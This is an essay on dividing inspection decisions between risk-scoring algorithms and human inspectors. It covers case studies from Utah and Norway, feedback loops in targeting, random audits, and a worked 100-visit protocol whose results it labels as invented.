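In *The Duty of Responsible Administration and the Problem of Police Accountability*, Sabel and Simon (2014) argue that recorded reasons are better than either strict rules or free discretion, because many public problems need more flexibility than rules allow and more openness than discretion usually brings. They would let officials act on their own initiative but require them to explain their decisions, and the agency would keep revising its policies in response.

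Child-welfare agencies in Alabama and Utah have tried something close to this. *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* (Noonan, Sabel and Simon, 2008) describes how caseworkers there have broad freedom to plan for each child but must write down the plan and the reasons for it, whatever their professional credentials. Reviewers then examine a sample of cases in depth and score both the child's situation and the agency's work.

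In Utah, these reviews showed that foster children who lived with relatives were doing less well than other foster children. Administrators reviewed more of these cases and concluded that staff had favoured relatives too strongly and given them too little training and support. They changed the guidelines, and results improved. The individual reasons mattered because administrators compared them and found a fault in the policy. Simon argues more generally, in an essay quoted by barnoldlaw (2013) in *Organisational Law*, that agencies should look for what a particular error reveals about the whole system.

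Such a review needs fewer cases than a statistical comparison. One of Utah's regions reviewed 24 cases in a year. If a problem affects 10 percent of cases, a random sample of 24 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one affected case (1 − 0.9²⁴). An inspectorate could read 24 overrides in an afternoon and find stock phrases or a broken data link, but it could not tell from them whether overrides raise the hit rate. Noonan and colleagues had only impressionistic evidence that the model improved results for children.

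### Planning routes inside the ranking

Boston's inspectors most often gave distance as their reason for departing from the list. An agency can avoid much of this problem by letting inspectors choose the order of visits within a month's list, so they can visit a distant restaurant on a day when they have other visits nearby instead of dropping it. The manager of another department described the practice as "clustering", which means picking likely violators in a single area.

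The agency can also let inspectors make small swaps, such as replacing a listed restaurant with a nearer one whose score is at most 5 percentage points lower. If the scores are accurate, 20 swaps would lose at most one hit on average (20 × 0.05). If each swap saves half an hour, the inspectors gain ten hours, enough for five more visits of two hours. With a hit rate of 25 percent, those visits would produce 1.25 hits, slightly more than the swaps lose. The agency should record these swaps separately from other overrides, because they are not evidence of whether inspectors can predict violations.

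### A field test in Norway

An agency can also divide the decisions that come after the inspector arrives. Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*, tested software that suggests what to check at a workplace. Norway's labour inspectorate normally uses 369 fixed checklists. The software instead builds one for each visit, in these steps:

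1. The inspector enters the firm's industry and municipality.
2. The software selects items from 1,967 possibilities, using the results of almost 60,000 past inspections to estimate how likely each is to reveal a violation.
3. The inspector answers a group of items.
4. The software updates its estimates and may suggest another item, naming the earlier answer that did most to prompt the suggestion.
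5. The inspector accepts or declines it.

Between March and October 2022, seven volunteer inspectors used the software in 69 inspections and ordinary checklists in 171 others. They found an average of 6.02 violations with the software and 3.70 without it, a difference of 63 percent. But nearly half of the inspections with the software were at hotels, restaurants and similar firms, where inspectors find the most violations. If the ordinary inspections had included the same mix of industries, their average would have been about 5.06, and the gain would have been 19 percent.

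| Industry | Violations per inspection with the software | With ordinary checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food | 9.03 | 7.50 |
| Construction | 2.94 | 2.88 |
| Others | 3.53 | 2.78 |

Flogard and colleagues call the increases outside construction significant, but if the margins they report are standard errors, chance could explain the difference in each industry. There is stronger evidence that inspectors found more violations per item checked. In accommodation and food, 53 percent of items revealed a violation with the software and 42 percent without it. Suggestions made during the visit revealed violations especially often, 49 percent of the time overall, and inspectors said they would not normally have thought of some of the violations.

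The study did not assign the software at random. Inspectors in both groups chose which firms to visit, so the study tests a way of inspecting rather than a way of choosing targets. Its result is still relevant to dividing decisions between inspector and algorithm, because the software reminded inspectors of possible violations but left them free to decline its suggestions. However, the researchers encouraged inspectors to accept every suggestion, so the study is weak evidence of how well they used that freedom.

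The test also shows why an agency should not rely only on past data. After weighting for industry, 24 percent of the items on the software's checklists revealed a violation in the field, compared with 32 or 50 percent in two earlier simulations of the same method. The rate for ordinary checklists was 17 or 18 percent in the field test and both simulations. The software's lists did better each time, but by much less in the field. Inspectors also found the changing lists harder to memorize and spent more time following up the extra violations.

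### How targeting feeds on its own results

Each inspection produces data for the next version of the score. If the agency inspects mostly where the old score was high, the new score will reflect that choice, which can create a feedback loop.

Suppose two districts have the same number of restaurants, and 20 percent of restaurants in each have a violation. For historical reasons, the agency makes 60 visits in the first district and 40 in the second. It finds 12 violations in the first and 8 in the second. If it then divides the next 100 visits in proportion to recorded violations, it will again make 60 and 40. The records will seem to support this split every year, although the two districts have the same violation rate. If the agency sends even more visits to the district with more recorded violations, the difference will grow.

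Using the hit rate instead of the number of violations solves this problem, since the rate is 20 percent in both districts. It does not help with premises that nobody visits. A restaurant that passed its last inspection may keep a low risk score for years after its kitchen deteriorates, because there is no new inspection result to correct it.

The way inspection results are coded can make the problem worse. Norwegian inspectors using the new software could mark an item as "not relevant", "not controlled" or "follow up later". The software treated all three as compliance because it distinguished only between finding a violation and not finding one. An item that inspectors often lacked time to check would therefore look safer than it was. Agencies should record items that inspectors did not check separately from items they checked and found compliant.

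Glaeser and colleagues warn that a short pilot may not show how a score performs over many years, partly because business owners may change their behaviour once they learn how the agency uses its records. For example, an owner might register a restaurant under a new company to clear its history of violations.

Random visits are the most direct protection. They bring in results from premises that both the score and the inspectors would have passed over, and they give every owner some chance of an inspection. The chances need not be equal. An agency might give large kitchens a chance of 1 in 20 and small ones 1 in 100, as long as it records these figures. It can then estimate the overall rate of violations by counting each large kitchen it visits as 20 and each small one as 100. A random draw covers only premises in the agency's register, so someone also has to look for businesses missing from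 it.

Random visits do not immediately make inspections more productive. In Verspeek's simulations, they widened coverage and might have helped with data collection, but did little directly to reduce the number of missed high-risk cases. The simulations did not fully include the benefit of better data, so they probably understate the long-run value of random visits.

### A protocol for 100 visits a month

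Suppose an agency can make 100 planned visits a month and handles urgent complaints separately. It assigns 70 visits by score, 20 by inspectors' choice and 10 at random:

1. Before they see the scores, inspectors name 30 premises in order of preference and record what they know about each.
2. The agency shows them the 80 premises with the highest scores and removes any that have closed or had a recent inspection, replacing them with the next on the ranking.
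3. The first 20 premises on the inspectors' list that are not among the 80 become the discretionary visits.
4. The inspectors ask to drop 20 of the 80 and give a reason code for each.
5. A lottery keeps 10 of these 20 and releases the other 10. With the 60 premises that nobody disputed, this makes 70 visits by score.
6. The agency draws 10 more premises at random from all those not yet considered.
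7. It combines the 100 visits into routes without marking how it chose each one.

Results are usually missing for premises that inspectors wanted to drop, and the lottery provides some of them. Because the 10 premises visited are chosen at random, they represent all 20 on average. A colleague should make each visit, since the inspector who asked for the change might search less hard to prove a point. Colleagues should also visit the inspectors' own choices where distance allows, so that the same people judge both groups. The released premises stay off the list for six months because they would otherwise return to the top every month.

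After six months, the invented results are:

| How the agency chose the premises | Visits | With a violation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By score, undisputed | 360 | 108 | 30% |
| By score, although inspectors asked to drop them | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| By inspectors' choice | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| At random | 60 | 8 | 13% |

The inspectors' choices had a hit rate 5 points higher than the premises they asked to drop. By the override-gain formula, granting all their requests would have added one hit a month (20 × 0.05). This estimate is very uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +18 points. The overrides could be doing anything from losing 1.5 hits a month to gaining 3.5.

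For two groups with n₁ and n₂ visits and a hit rate of about p, the margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With a hit rate of 25 percent, this gives:

| Comparison after six months | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Inspectors' choices and undisputed premises | 9 points |
| Disputed and undisputed premises | 12 points |
| Inspectors' choices and disputed premises | 13 points |

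With six months of data, the agency can therefore detect only differences of roughly ten points or more. Even the 10-point gap between disputed and undisputed premises in the example is just within the range that chance could produce. The true gap would have to be about 1.4 times the margin, or 13 to 19 points, for the agency to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. After two years the margins would be half as large.

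Only the random visits let the agency estimate how many premises outside the other groups have a violation. If there are 2,000 such premises, a 13 percent hit rate suggests that about 270 have one, though the true number could be anywhere from about 140 to 480. If the 10 monthly random visits had gone to premises with a 25 percent hit rate, inspectors would have found only about one more violation a month, on top of the 26 they did find.

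The agency can adjust the shares as evidence builds up. To decide whether to give inspectors more than 20 visits, it should compare their choices with the lowest-ranked of the premises chosen by score, because a larger quota would replace those visits. Comparing their choices with all the premises chosen by score would make the inspectors look worse than they are.

### Should good judges of exceptions get more freedom?

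It seems fair to give wider override rights to officials whose overrides prove right. Bail judges who did better than the algorithm in earlier cases tended to do so again in later ones, so some people probably do have this skill, but they are hard to identify. If five inspectors share the 100 visits, each has only 24 discretionary visits and 12 disputed ones in six months, which gives a margin of error of about 30 points for one inspector. Even if all five were equally good, the one with the best record would appear about 18 points better than the average by luck alone.

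An agency that rewarded this inspector would mostly be rewarding luck. It could wait several years for more evidence, but the inspector might move to another district or the model might change. A more practical approach is to extend rights according to the type of reason for a visit. If premises with a credible complaint have a high hit rate across all inspectors, every inspector could visit them without using up the quota. If "the place looks run-down" proves to be a poor reason, the agency can stop accepting it from anyone.

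Managers should also not treat inspectors' confidence as evidence of skill. Glaeser and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others on companies that used job tests, which found that managers who appeared to override the test scores made worse hires on average. Like inspectors, these hiring managers had the authority to make exceptions, and they may sincerely have believed they knew better.

### Costs, gaming and objections

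The protocol's paperwork would take the whole team about four hours a month, assuming 20 requests to drop premises, 30 proposed visits and five minutes per form. The agency also needs someone to run the lottery, read the reasons and correct the data, and a small inspectorate may not have such a person. It could start by using an average of past violations as its score and recording overrides in a spreadsheet, then add the lottery later.

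Inspectors can game the rules in several ways. They might pick the least troublesome code. They might also use their discretionary visits on restaurants they already know to be dirty, which raises their hit rate without uncovering anything new. Weighting violations by severity in advance, and counting only those the agency did not already know about, helps prevent this. Inspectors might also record minor faults more readily at premises they chose themselves, and unmarked visits by colleagues help prevent that. Linking pay or promotion directly to override results would make all of these problems worse.

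Some inspectors will see the lottery as a sign of distrust. They may also reasonably object to visiting a restaurant they have said is clean. The agency can explain that these visits are the only way for them to prove they were right, and it should show them the results. It must also act on what inspectors report, because one who enters the same missing fact every month and sees no change will soon stop filling in the field.

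The most serious objection to the quota is that it could delay an inspector who learns of an immediate danger, such as a chained fire exit. The protocol should let inspectors go there at once, outside the 100 planned visits, and explain afterwards. Managers can then check whether these cases were really urgent, since inspectors who have run out of discretionary visits will otherwise be tempted to use this exception to get around the quota.
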